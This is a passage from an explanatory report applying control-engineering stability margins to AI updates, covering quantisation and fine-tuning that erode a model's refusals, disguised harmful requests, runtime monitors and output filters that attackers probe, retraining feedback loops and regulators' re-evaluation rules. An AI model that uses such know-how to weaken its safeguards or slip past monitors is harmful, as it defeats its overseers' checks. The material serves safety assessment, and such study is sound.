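where $v$ is a random direction and $\beta$ sets the distance. Averaged over many directions, $g$ is the gradient of the loss for a noisy model, so the refinement favours flat regions, as training with Gaussian noise does. This is zeroth-order optimisation, meaning that it needs no exact gradients. The refinement took 152 seconds, against 1,147 for the safety training, and about a third of the memory.

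Rounding both the weights and the internal signals of the original model to 4 bits raised its attack success rate from 8.3% to 37.0%. Ordinary safety training reduced the rounded model's rate to 25.0%, and refinement reduced it to 17.7%, so most of the gain came from ordinary training. The other improvements from refinement were smaller, and under one kind of weight noise, one of the three scores worsened from 14.7% to 15.6%. The test list has 300 requests, so a difference of one percentage point is only three requests and is not reliable.

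Their measurements also show that quantisation can weaken a model's refusals more than random noise does, even when it does less damage to the model's general ability. Rounding only the weights of the original model to 4 bits raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 8.3 to 9.0, while random weight noise raised it to 10.4. Yet the attack success rate was 18.3% after rounding and 11.0% with the noise. A model's tolerance of random noise can therefore overstate how well it will withstand quantisation.

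### Going back, and keeping a safe controller ready

Developers can restore the previous version instead of repairing the new one, a method called rollback. This restores the old parameters exactly, and it also restores the old margin if neither the plant nor the users have changed in the meantime. With $k = 0.5$, the dish has a gain margin of 4. If technicians have since fitted a motor three times as strong, rollback gives a margin of only 1.33.

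Rollback also helps only after someone notices the problem, and it cannot undo what the faulty version has already done. If the developer has published that version's parameters, other people still have their copies after the rollback.

For a physical plant, engineers can set up a fallback in advance. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, runs an unverified advanced controller alongside a simple, verified one. A monitor lets the advanced controller act only while the simple one could still keep the plant safe.

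Take the unstable plant $\dot x = x + u$ again, and suppose the actuator can only deliver $u$ between −1 and 1. The backup controller pushes towards zero as hard as it can, which works as long as $x$ is between −1 and 1. Beyond that, the plant grows faster than the actuator can push it back. If the monitor checks the state every $T$ seconds, it has to assume that the learned controller will push the wrong way at full strength until the next check. Starting from $x_0$, the state would then reach $(x_0 + 1)e^T - 1$. Keeping this below 1 requires

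$$x_0 < 2e^{-T} - 1 .$$

A monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds can leave the learned controller in control up to $x = 0.81$, while one that checks every 0.5 seconds has to take over at $x = 0.21$.

The guarantee from this calculation depends on the plant model, the sensors, the monitor and the backup, but not on the learned controller, so developers can retrain the controller without proving the guarantee again. If the plant's state grows faster than the model predicts, the recoverable range is smaller than 1 and the monitor may switch too late. The backup therefore needs its own margin, and the monitor should not switch back and forth so quickly that it destabilises the loop.

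The X-15-3 had no such monitor, so only Major Adams could have switched off its adaptive controller.

In a looser version for language models, a developer can have a separate filter check each answer before it is sent, and replace any that fails with a standard refusal or an older model's answer. This limits the damage from a bad update, but the filter is usually a learned model too, so it has an error rate instead of a proved recoverable range, and attackers can look for answers that it misses.

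### Measuring the repaired version

A repair changes the parameters, so it is also an update, and it may restore the intended margin without restoring the others. At $k = 0.948$, the dish has its required disk margin of 0.353 and a gain margin of 6.5 dB, but its phase margin is only 23°, which fails NASA's 30° requirement. Meeting that requirement as well would mean lowering $k$ to about 0.77.

The same can happen with language models. After fine-tuning on code with Zhang and colleagues' protection, Llama 3.1 8B complied with none of the harmful requests when the researchers asked directly, but with 17.6% when they disguised the requests using one of the stronger known attacks. The protection still helped greatly, since the unprotected model complied every time, but repeating only the direct test would have missed the remaining weakness.

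A good score after a repair is weak evidence that the repair will survive the next update. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training on 100 harmless examples was enough to undo extra safety training. A developer who expects to update a repaired model again should therefore fine-tune a copy and test that too. If the developer used a test set to choose among several repairs, the final measurement needs fresh test cases.

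## Does the cycle of retraining have a stability margin of its own?

Repairing one version restores its margin, but once people use that version, it affects the data for the next one. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on the result. Traffic forecasts instead become less accurate when drivers follow them, because drivers crowd onto the road with the shortest predicted time and slow it down. In both cases, retraining creates a feedback loop that can be unstable even if every version fits its training data perfectly.

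### Retraining as a feedback loop

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence what they predict, which they call performative. Write $R(\theta,\varphi)$ for the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on the data that result from using a model with parameters $\varphi$. In repeated risk minimisation, each version has the lowest possible average loss on the data that the previous version produced:

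$$R(\theta_{t+1},\theta_t) = \min_\theta R(\theta,\theta_t).$$

A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns it unchanged. The definition assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it.

Suppose a service predicts a single quantity whose mean is $1 + e\theta$ when the service predicts $\theta$. With squared loss, the best prediction is the mean of the data, so each retraining replaces $\theta$ with $1 + e\theta$. The table starts from a prediction of 0.

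| $e$ | First five retrainings | After 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44, 4.10 | 8.78 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.64, 6.11 | 57.3 | none |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63, 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −1.1 | 1, −0.1, 1.11, −0.22, 1.24 | −2.73 | none |

Any change in one version's prediction reappears in the next version multiplied by $e$, so $e$ is the loop gain of retraining. The predictions converge if $e$ lies between −1 and 1, and the gain margin is $1/|e|$. At $e = 0.5$ the feedback could double before retraining stopped converging, while at $e = 0.9$ it could grow by only 11%. In the two examples of drift in the dish motor's gain parameter $k$, moving halfway towards 0.9 each time is a loop gain of 0.5, and rising by 20% each time is a loop gain of 1.2.

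The first few versions barely show whether a loop will converge. After three retrainings, the prediction is 2.71 in the loop that converges to 10 and 3.31 in the loop that never converges, and both are still rising. Convergence is also slow when the loop gain is close to one. The distance to the limit falls below 1% of its starting value after seven retrainings at $e = 0.5$, but takes 44 at $e = 0.9$. With monthly retraining, 44 retrainings take almost four years, and the outside world will probably have changed by then.

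### When retraining converges

For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence with three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. (They measure this with the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.) The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the gradient of the loss can change when a data point or the parameters move by one unit. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the smallest curvature of the loss, so the gradient grows by at least $\gamma$ for each unit of distance from the best parameters. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

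$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

To see why, take any two models $\theta$ and $\varphi$, and let $G(\theta)$ and $G(\varphi)$ be the versions that retraining produces from them. On the data from $\varphi$, the average gradient at $G(\varphi)$ is zero, because the loss is lowest there. The data from $\theta$ differ by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\varphi\|$, so on those data the average gradient at $G(\varphi)$ has a length of at most $\beta\varepsilon\|\theta-\varphi\|$. But the lowest loss on the data from $\theta$ is at $G(\theta)$, so strong convexity requires the same gradient to have a length of at least $\gamma\|G(\theta)-G(\varphi)\|$. Together these give

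$$\|G(\theta)-G(\varphi)\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\varphi\|.$$

If the ratio is below one, each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most that ratio, so repeated retraining leads to the same stable model from any starting point.

The ratio is therefore an upper bound on the loop gain. For the single prediction, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2 and the ratio is exactly $|e|$. For a larger model, the ratio can overestimate the gain because it combines the strongest response of the data with the flattest part of the loss, even if these occur in different directions. So a ratio above one does not prove that retraining will diverge.

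The condition cannot be relaxed without further assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues show that for any $\beta$ and $\gamma$, retraining fails to converge on some problem once the ratio reaches one. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge however weak the feedback is. In their example, the loss is $\beta y\theta$, the parameter $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome $y$ equals $\varepsilon\theta$. When $\theta$ is positive, so is the outcome, and the loss is lowest at $\theta = -1$. Retraining moves the parameter there, which makes the outcome negative and moves the lowest loss to $\theta = 1$. The parameter then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, for any positive $\varepsilon$.

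### A stable model can still be a bad one

At $e = 0.9$, the stable prediction and the outcome are both 10, so the data confirm the model, but the outcome would be 1 if the prediction had no influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. A bank's stable model may correctly predict defaults that the bank's own interest rates helped to cause.

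A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest loss either. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin with a feature $X$ that is either 1 or −1. The coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, and the model predicts $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, retraining settles at $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$. When $X = 1$, this model predicts 75% and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The lowest loss is at $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.33$, where the model predicts 83% but the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. The model at $\theta = 0.33$ still has a slightly lower squared loss (0.183 against 0.188) because its influence makes the coin easier to predict.

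Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second route to a low loss steering, as opposed to learning. The model with the lowest loss is therefore not necessarily a good one, since a platform could reach that loss by making its users more predictable. That model is also hard to find. A developer can check that a model is stable by retraining it on current data, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking whether it has the lowest possible loss requires knowing how the data would respond to every other model. The difference matters less when the feedback is weak. If the loss changes by at most $L$ when a data point moves by one unit, the stable model and the lowest-loss model are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart.

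The retraining cycle's margin is also separate from the version margin. If retraining moved the dish's $k$ halfway towards 1.9 each time, the cycle would have a comfortable gain margin of 2. But the motor loop would end up with a gain margin of 1.05, and a motor 6% stronger than expected would make it unstable.

### Neural networks

The convergence proof assumes a strongly convex loss, so it does not apply to the weights of a neural network. A strongly convex loss has exactly one lowest point, but many settings of the weights can compute the same function and so have the same loss.

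Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by working with predictions instead of weights, much as the ν-gap compares the responses of controllers instead of their parameters. People respond to a model's predictions, after all, and never see its weights. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when it isn't in the weights. Their condition is

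$$\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{\gamma} < 1,$$

where $\gamma$ is now the curvature of the loss with respect to the prediction and $M$ is the largest gradient with respect to the prediction. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ compares the change in the data with the squared change in predictions. The constant $C$ allows for inputs becoming rarer: it is at most 2 if no kind of input becomes less than half as common as it was originally.

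The condition applies only if models change how common each kind of case is without introducing new kinds, because it uses the χ² divergence to measure changes in the data, and that divergence is otherwise infinite. The condition also assumes that the average of any two available predictors is available too, which is not true of a network of fixed size. For networks trained with squared error, the left-hand side of the condition doubles, and retraining is only guaranteed to come close to the stable predictor. How close depends on how well the network can approximate the best prediction.

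One experiment tested whether retraining converges, using real credit records and a two-layer network with six hidden units. In the simulation, the bank rejects each applicant with a probability equal to the model's prediction plus a constant $\delta$, and rejected applicants swap their changeable details for those of someone chosen at random. The theory guarantees convergence for networks if $\delta$ is above 0.67, and the results at 0.7 and 0.9 agreed with it. At $\delta = 0.9$, however, the bank rejects at least 90% of applicants whatever the model predicts, so the model has very little influence on the data. The experiment therefore confirms the theory where the feedback is weak, but provides little evidence about a model that decides most of what happens to its users.

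### Data that do not respond

Some people never see a prediction or don't act on it. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) shows that if a share $a$ of the data does not respond to the model, the bound on the loop gain is multiplied by $1-a$. In the single-prediction example, suppose $e = 1.1$ but a fifth of the data has a mean of 1 whatever the service predicts. The overall mean is then $1 + 0.88\,\theta$, and retraining converges to about 8.3 instead of diverging.

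But the data that do not respond to the model can change for other reasons, and the loop amplifies those changes. If the mean of that fifth rises from 1 to 2, the average of all the data initially rises by only 0.2, but the stable prediction rises from 8.3 to 10. Lee and Zrnic found a similar trade-off in simulations with the credit records of 30,000 people. A larger unresponsive share of the data kept retraining closer to the stable model when that share stayed fixed, but made the results worse when it moved at random.

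### Which predictions survive strong feedback?

Developers can also reduce the loop gain by penalising large predictions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a "stable signal", which the model does not influence, and $\beta$ times the current prediction. (This $\beta$ is the feedback strength, written $e$ above, not the smoothness of the loss.) Adding a penalty of $\delta$ times the squared prediction to the squared loss divides the loop gain by $1+\delta$. A large enough penalty therefore makes retraining converge however strong the positive feedback is.

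Suppose two videos have stable signals of 1 and 2, the feedback is 1.1, and the platform starts with badly wrong predictions of 20 for the worse video and 1 for the better one. Without a penalty, both predictions grow forever and the worse video stays ahead. With a penalty of $\delta = 0.5$, the loop gain falls to 0.73. The better video overtakes the worse one at the seventh retraining, and the predictions settle at 2.5 for the worse video and 5 for the better one.

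These predictions are still a third below the actual outcomes of 3.75 and 7.5. Hardt acknowledges that the predictions preserve the ranking but not the absolute values. He also gives a formula for recovering the stable point of the original, unpenalised loss. In this example, the formula gives −10 and −20. This result meets the formal definition of a stable point, but it ranks the videos in the wrong order, and ordinary retraining would move away from it.

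If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Hardt proves that the ranking then approaches that of the stable signal for any strength of positive feedback, except from a starting point exactly opposite to the signal. In his example, a click depends 90% on the platform's own ranking and 10% on the item's quality. The bound on the error then shrinks by only 10% per retraining, so reducing it tenfold takes 22 retrainings.

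These results are less reassuring when feedback differs between items. If one video has a signal of 1 and a feedback of 0.9, and another has a signal of 2 and a feedback of 0.5, ordinary retraining settles at 10 and 4, which puts the worse video ahead. A penalty of 0.5 narrowly corrects the order, giving 1.67 and 2. A stable signal also only has to be independent of the model, so a misleading title that attracts clicks wherever the platform shows it would count as one.

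### Choosing among past versions at random

All these methods need some limit on how the data respond. Real responses can jump, for example when an institution acts on every prediction below a cutoff. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Then no prediction is stable, and retraining from 0 gives 1, 0, 1, 0 without end. Even where a stable model exists, sometimes nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding it.

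Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by keeping every version of the model and choosing one at random for each prediction. They prove that this mixture is nearly stable, however the data change in response to the model, if the versions come from a no-regret algorithm. Over a long run, the average loss of such an algorithm approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. No-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the next data, so they also hold when the data come from people responding to the model.

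Retraining is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex and each version trains on the whole history instead of only the latest data. The shortfall from stability after $T$ versions is then proportional to $(1+\ln T)/T$. In the cutoff example, training on the whole history gives 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.5.

Stability in this sense is weaker than it sounds. With $e = 1.1$, training on the whole history slows the runaway growth enormously: after 100 retrainings the prediction is 6.7, compared with about 138,000 when each version uses only the latest data. But it is still rising, and the outcome at that point is 8.3. The theorem also requires the parameters to stay within fixed limits. With an upper limit of 100, this example satisfies the theorem because no fixed prediction would have done much better on the recorded data. A developer could have a nearly stable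 mixture and still find every new version higher than the last. (For $e = -1.1$, where the latest data alone produce growing swings, using the whole history does make the predictions settle, at 0.48.)

### Models trained on their own output

Language models create a similar loop when their output ends up in the training data of later models. Hardt analyses an ideal case in which training reproduces the distribution of the data exactly. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of the next word in real text, $P_t$ the current model's distribution, and $\lambda$ the share of generated text in the next training set. Then

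$$P_{t+1} - P^* = \lambda\,(P_t - P^*),$$

so the loop gain is the share of generated text. With 90% generated text, 35% of the original error remains after ten retrainings and 1% after 44. The share of real text can even shrink over time, as long as it does not shrink too fast. If the real share is $1/t$ from the second round onwards, the error still goes to zero. If it is $1/t^2$, half the error remains forever.

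Keeping all the old data makes the error fall more slowly. If every round adds new text to a growing pool and a tenth of the additions are real, the error falls roughly as $t^{-0.1}$, so the total number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold to halve it. Replacing the data each round with a mixture that is 90% generated halves the error in seven rounds.

With no real text, $\lambda = 1$ and the ideal model never changes, but researchers have observed otherwise in practice. Hardt cites 2024 reports by Shumailov and others and by Alemohammad and others that models repeatedly trained on generated data can lose part of the original distribution or degrade in other ways, a problem now known as model collapse. He also cites findings by Bertrand and others and by Gerstgrasser and others that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise repeated training.

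Sampling explains part of the difference. If a word has a probability of one in 1,000, a training set of 1,000 generated words will miss it 37% of the time. A model that copies this training set exactly will never produce the word again, so rare words gradually disappear. Adding real text brings them back, but retraining still amplifies sampling error. When each round uses a new sample of the same size, the long-run random error in a word's frequency is about $1/\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$ times that of a single sample. This factor is 2.3 with 90% generated text ($\lambda = 0.9$) and 7.1 with 99% ($\lambda = 0.99$).

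The loop gain can also exceed $\lambda$ if the generated text differs systematically from the model's own probabilities. Developers often make a model favour its more likely words when it writes. Suppose this squares the odds, so that a word with a probability of 51% against one alternative appears 52% of the time. This doubles small imbalances, so the loop gain near an even split is $2\lambda$. If real text uses two words equally often and 60% of the training data is generated, the gain is 1.2. The even split is then unstable, and the model drifts until it gives one word a probability of 72%. The real text in the training data limits this drift but doesn't prevent it, so a safe share of generated text depends on how developers sample and filter it.

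### Measuring the loop gain of a real system

A worst-case bound is of little use to a developer who does not know how strongly people respond. Hardt shows how to calculate the loop gain from three successive versions. If $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are their predictions on the same inputs, the gain is

$$b = \frac{\langle f_2 - f_1,\; f_1 - f_0\rangle}{\|f_1 - f_0\|^2},$$

which compares the latest change with the one before. For the single prediction with $e = 1.1$, this is $(2.1-1)/(1-0) = 1.1$. Two retrainings are enough to reveal that the loop is unstable, long before the predictions become absurd.

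The formula assumes that nothing else changes. Suppose the true gain is 0.5 but the constant part of the outcome also rises by 0.5 between retrainings. The predictions are then 0, 1 and 2, and the formula gives 1.0. Random variation instead makes the formula underestimate the gain. Once a loop with a gain of 0.9 has settled, the remaining differences between versions come mostly from the random choice of training data, and the formula gives about −0.05, so a developer could easily conclude that there is no feedback.

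The studies described here offer little evidence about real systems. Perdomo and colleagues, Mofakhami and colleagues, and Lee and Zrnic all used real credit records but simulated how applicants would respond. Farina and Perdomo describe the closest thing to a field measurement, which comes from public schools in Wisconsin. Students whose predicted chance of graduating is just below a cutoff receive extra help, and the actual graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. This shows that a prediction system can change outcomes, but a jump has no finite slope to use as a loop gain.

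An experiment would separate the model's influence from other changes. Lee and Zrnic describe a training method that gives two halves of the population slightly different models, a design a developer could also use to measure feedback. If one half receives a prediction of 10.1 and the other 9.9, and their average outcomes differ by 0.18, the loop gain is 0.18/0.2, or 0.9. The estimate would be wrong if the halves affect each other. For example, drivers who receive different forecasts share the same roads, so a traffic jam caused by one half would slow the other, and the comparison would miss part of the feedback.

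## What do regulators and developers require after an update?

Regulators usually deal with updates one at a time. They decide which changes need review, what the maker has to check again and what standard the new version has to meet. They rarely ask how one version affects the data for the next.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft, explains in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* how it plans to handle systems that learn. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get some changes approved in advance, under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The European Union regulates AI through a general law, the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models can comply with part of it by following a code of practice, whose safety rules are in the European Commission's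 *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Rules | What counts as a change | What the maker checks again | Baseline | Numerical margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, systems fixed in service | Any new version | The safety of that version | Fixed safety requirements | No general figure |
| FDA, changes planned in advance | A change described in the authorised plan | Whatever the plan specifies | Left to the plan | Left to the plan |
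| AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Compliance with the Act | The Act's requirements | No general figure |
| Code of Practice | Anything that materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks | The model's systemic risks | The developer's own risk tiers, or an earlier "safe reference model" | Required, but the developer chooses its size |

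### Aircraft

After changing a conventional flight controller, engineers can recalculate its gain and phase margins and compare them with fixed figures, typically 6 dB and 45°. The FAA acknowledges that the industry still lacks a method for assuring the safety of learned systems, let alone fixed figures like these.

The FAA distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI. A learned system is trained before approval and then stays fixed in service. Its maker may retrain it on recorded flight data, but every new version must go through safety assurance before use, even if retraining barely changed the weights.

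Engineers can limit retesting after a change to conventional software because they derive each component's requirements from those of the system above it, and so can trace which requirements the change affects. The FAA points out that this doesn't work for learned components, because nobody can trace thousands of weights back to a higher-level requirement. Retraining may alter all the weights at once, and the design documents would not show which of the old test results still hold. One response the FAA suggests is extensive stress testing of the learned component, followed by further tests of the system and the whole aircraft.

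Makers can therefore update only as often as they can produce this evidence. The FAA wants methods that are "sufficient and proportional" for a revision, but is still working out what those would be. Tools that reuse an old proof, such as IVAN, are obvious candidates for small networks because they save the most work when the update is small.

A fixed system can also lose margin without an update if its operating conditions change. Its maker has to consider the full range of operating conditions over the product's life. If conditions later move outside that range, the FAA would handle the problem through the in-service safety programme it uses for ordinary equipment.

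A learning system keeps changing while the aircraft operates, so no one can approve each version. The FAA concludes that assurance must cover the learning process itself, and treats this as a research topic. It suggests that new rules may be needed for active monitoring or recurrent certification. The X-15's MH-96 autopilot, which adjusted its own gain in flight, would have counted as a learning system. Recertifying it every few months would have done little good, because its gain could climb too high within a single flight.

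In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) also warned that learned systems may be sensitive to model updates, as well as to changes in operating conditions, data quality and cyber threats. Its framework includes configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use. The amount of evidence should depend on the safety risk and on how heavily people rely on the system.

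Detailed European rules are still in draft. In November 2025 EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which its consultation page describes as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to an unofficial summary, 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, the draft excludes systems that learn in service and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If the summary is right, the draft does not cover learning in service, which the FAA also considers unsolved, and probably does not cover most primary flight controls.

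In June, EASA (2026) opened for comment a separate paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations where the human user is remote or absent. Guidance on reinforcement learning does not by itself permit a system to learn in service, because an engineer could train a controller by reinforcement learning in simulation, as Junnarkar and colleagues did, and freeze it before installing it.

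### Medical devices

A device that uses AI may need repeated adjustments, and its maker might have to apply to the FDA separately for each one. The National Law Review describes predetermined change control plans as the FDA's answer to this problem. The maker submits a plan with the device, and the FDA can then authorise both the device and its future modifications.

A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the maker intends to make. The modification protocol describes how the maker will develop, test and introduce them. The impact assessment covers how the changes could affect the device's safety and effectiveness.

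Suppose a company sells software that looks for eye disease in retinal scans, and expects hospitals to buy two new kinds of camera. In the description, the company would say that it will retrain the software on scans from those cameras. In the protocol, it would explain where the scans will come from and how it will test each version, perhaps requiring the software to detect at least 90% of diseased eyes with every camera. In the impact assessment, it would acknowledge that retraining on scans from the new cameras could make the software less accurate with the old one.

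A retrained version detects 94% and 92% of cases with the new cameras, but only 88% with the old one. The company cannot release it under the plan, even though it does what the company wanted. A later version that passes every test but also claims to detect a second disease would be outside the plan, because that change wasn't in the description. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a modification is exempt from further authorisation only if the plan specifies it and the maker follows the plan in carrying it out.

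Such a plan is roughly like a certified box in weight space, since it approves a whole set of future versions before any of them exists. It defines the set by how the maker produces and tests a version rather than by the version's parameter values, so it works for a network of any size. Unlike a box with a sound proof, though, it requires the maker to test each new version, and the approval is only as good as those tests.

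A plan that compares each version only with its predecessor allows the bio-creep that Feng and colleagues simulated. Makers who also compare each version with the originally authorised device have to keep the original version working. According to the Mondaq commentary, the final guidance has a section on version control and maintenance that the 2023 draft lacked.

FDA (2024) described this approach as often the least burdensome for manufacturers. That is plausible for the camera example, where the company knows in advance what will change. The approach helps less with unforeseen changes, such as a new disease or a sudden shift in the patients a hospital treats.

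### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a comparable rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

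Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. A provider could define the allowed changes by specifying limits on performance or, in principle, by confining the parameters to a certified region.

Under this definition, a provider has to test the new version after an unplanned update before it knows whether the law requires a new assessment, because that depends on whether the change affects compliance. Guessing from the training data would be unwise, since training on even harmless examples removed most of a model's refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

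### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Code's safety chapter applies to developers whose models could pose "systemic" risks, such as enabling biological attacks or large cyberattacks, or escaping human control. Following the Code is voluntary, according to the European Commission, but the obligations in the AI Act are binding. The experts who led the drafting assumed these obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of such models.

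Each company has to write its own safety framework, stating and justifying when it will run quick evaluations, which it can automate. It may set these points by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or user access, the compute the model uses to answer, or the tools the model can use. If the results are worrying, the company has to investigate further and may have to carry out a full risk assessment.

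The trigger for evaluation determines which updates are checked. A company might, for instance, run its evaluations whenever training compute has doubled. This trigger would have missed Guo and colleagues' update, which needed hardly any compute. Evaluating after every round of further training would have caught it, provided that the evaluation included harmful requests. Compute is a more sensible trigger for new capabilities, because models generally need more training to acquire them than to stop refusing harmful requests.

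Under the European Commission's chapter, a developer has to carry out a full assessment before a model first goes on the market. It also has to repeat the assessment, and update the report it sends to the EU's AI Office, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risks. The examples of such grounds go well beyond updates to the parameters:

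- further training, new tools, or more computation for each answer
- new uses, or integration into other systems
- a serious accident or near miss, including one with a similar model
- better evaluation methods, or evidence that the old evaluations were misleading

This breadth makes sense because the evidence for a model's safety can weaken even when its weights stay the same. A model can do more when it has a web browser, and an attack discovered in March also works on the model released in January.

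If the developer deliberately alters a model in a way that undermines the earlier case, it must complete the new assessment and report before the altered version goes on sale. After an outside event, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete them. The developer must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed or it will release a more capable model within a month.

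The Commission's chapter gives at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an appropriate period for most evaluations of systemic risk. A developer that made a material change every month would therefore be evaluating almost all the time. However, developers need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and smaller updates don't require a full assessment. The Code therefore allows nightly updates only if each one is immaterial, and somebody has to notice when their combined effect becomes material.

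### Comparing a model with a safe predecessor

Developers can avoid part of the work by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls the safe reference model. Such a model needs no independent external evaluation and no six-monthly report. To qualify, it must meet these conditions for a given risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
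- On quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, its scores are no higher than the reference model's. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference, for example in the safeguards, that it could expect to raise the risk materially.

The capability tests would not detect a loss of refusal, and could even be easier to pass after one. In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuning that weakened refusal also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge. A model damaged in this way would easily score below its predecessor and so pass. The result would then depend on the condition about known differences, but a developer who has not tested refusal may not know of any. Running the same harmful requests on both versions would close this gap with little effort.

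The reference model is a fixed baseline, which should prevent slow drift. But a model that was on the market before the European Commission published the chapter can serve as the reference without ever having been fully assessed, if the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. The baseline may therefore be less well understood than the word "safe" implies.

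If a model approved by comparison could become the next reference, ten minor increases in capability might add up to a major one. A newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, which should prevent this, but models approved by comparison may complete parts of that assessment in reduced form, and the Code does not specify whether a reduced assessment is enough. Developers can avoid the question by always comparing with the last model they assessed in full.

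If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone finds a serious flaw in it, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it had skipped. Models approved by comparison with it can stay on the market in the meantime.

### How large should a safety margin be?

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, developers following the Code must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They then apply a safety margin to allow for later gains in capability, evaluations that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The European Commission's chapter requires the margin to be "appropriate" but leaves its size to the developer.

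Suppose a tier begins when a model solves 50% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and a new version solves 25% of 200 sampled tasks. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true rate is at most 8.7 percentage points above the measured 25%, with 95% confidence.

The evaluators may also have got lower performance from the model than a determined user would. The Code suggests looking at how accurate similar assessments were in the past. Suppose the developer has records for 19 earlier models, and better prompting and tools later raised each of their scores by at most 12 points. If the new model is the same kind of model, the chance that its score will rise by more than 12 points is at most 1 in 20.

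Finally, people will keep building better tools around the model after its release. Write $\hat s$ for the measured score, $e$ for the allowance for sampling error, $g$ for the allowance for weak evaluation, $r$ for the growth per month after release, $T$ for the number of months until the next assessment and $c$ for the tier. The developer needs

$$\hat s + e + g + rT \le c .$$

Here the first three terms come to $25 + 8.7 + 12 = 45.7$, which leaves 4.3 points for growth. If the score grows by half a point a month, the developer can wait 8.6 months before assessing the model again. At one point a month, it can wait only 4.3 months, so the six-monthly report would come too late. The choice of margin therefore depends on the trigger points, because a developer that evaluates more often can manage with a smaller margin.

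An update that raises the score from 25% to 30% uses up all the remaining room. The model would still be 20 points below the tier's 50% threshold, but the sum is now 50.7 before any growth is added. The two statistical allowances together can also fail up to 10% of the time, which few people would accept for a serious risk.

The 12 is probably the weakest number, because it assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and developers train new models to be different. A record of 19 comparable evaluations may also be hard to assemble, since the tests and the methods for getting a model's best performance keep changing.

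The Code has no corresponding calculation for safeguards. It requires developers to make them "sufficiently robust" against attacks such as harmful fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model, and to consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. This comes close to requiring an update tolerance. For a model whose parameters anyone can download, the developer could state that tolerance as the number of training steps the safeguards withstand, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models.

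### Is this a margin in the engineering sense?

The Code has good reasons to borrow the word "margin" from control engineering. Control engineers leave a gain margin because their model of the plant may be wrong and because the plant may change, and the Code's reasons are much the same. The usual 6 dB is a convention based on experience, so AI may lack an agreed number simply because these evaluations are so new. The Code also requires developers to report the margins they used and the foreseeable conditions under which their case would no longer hold.

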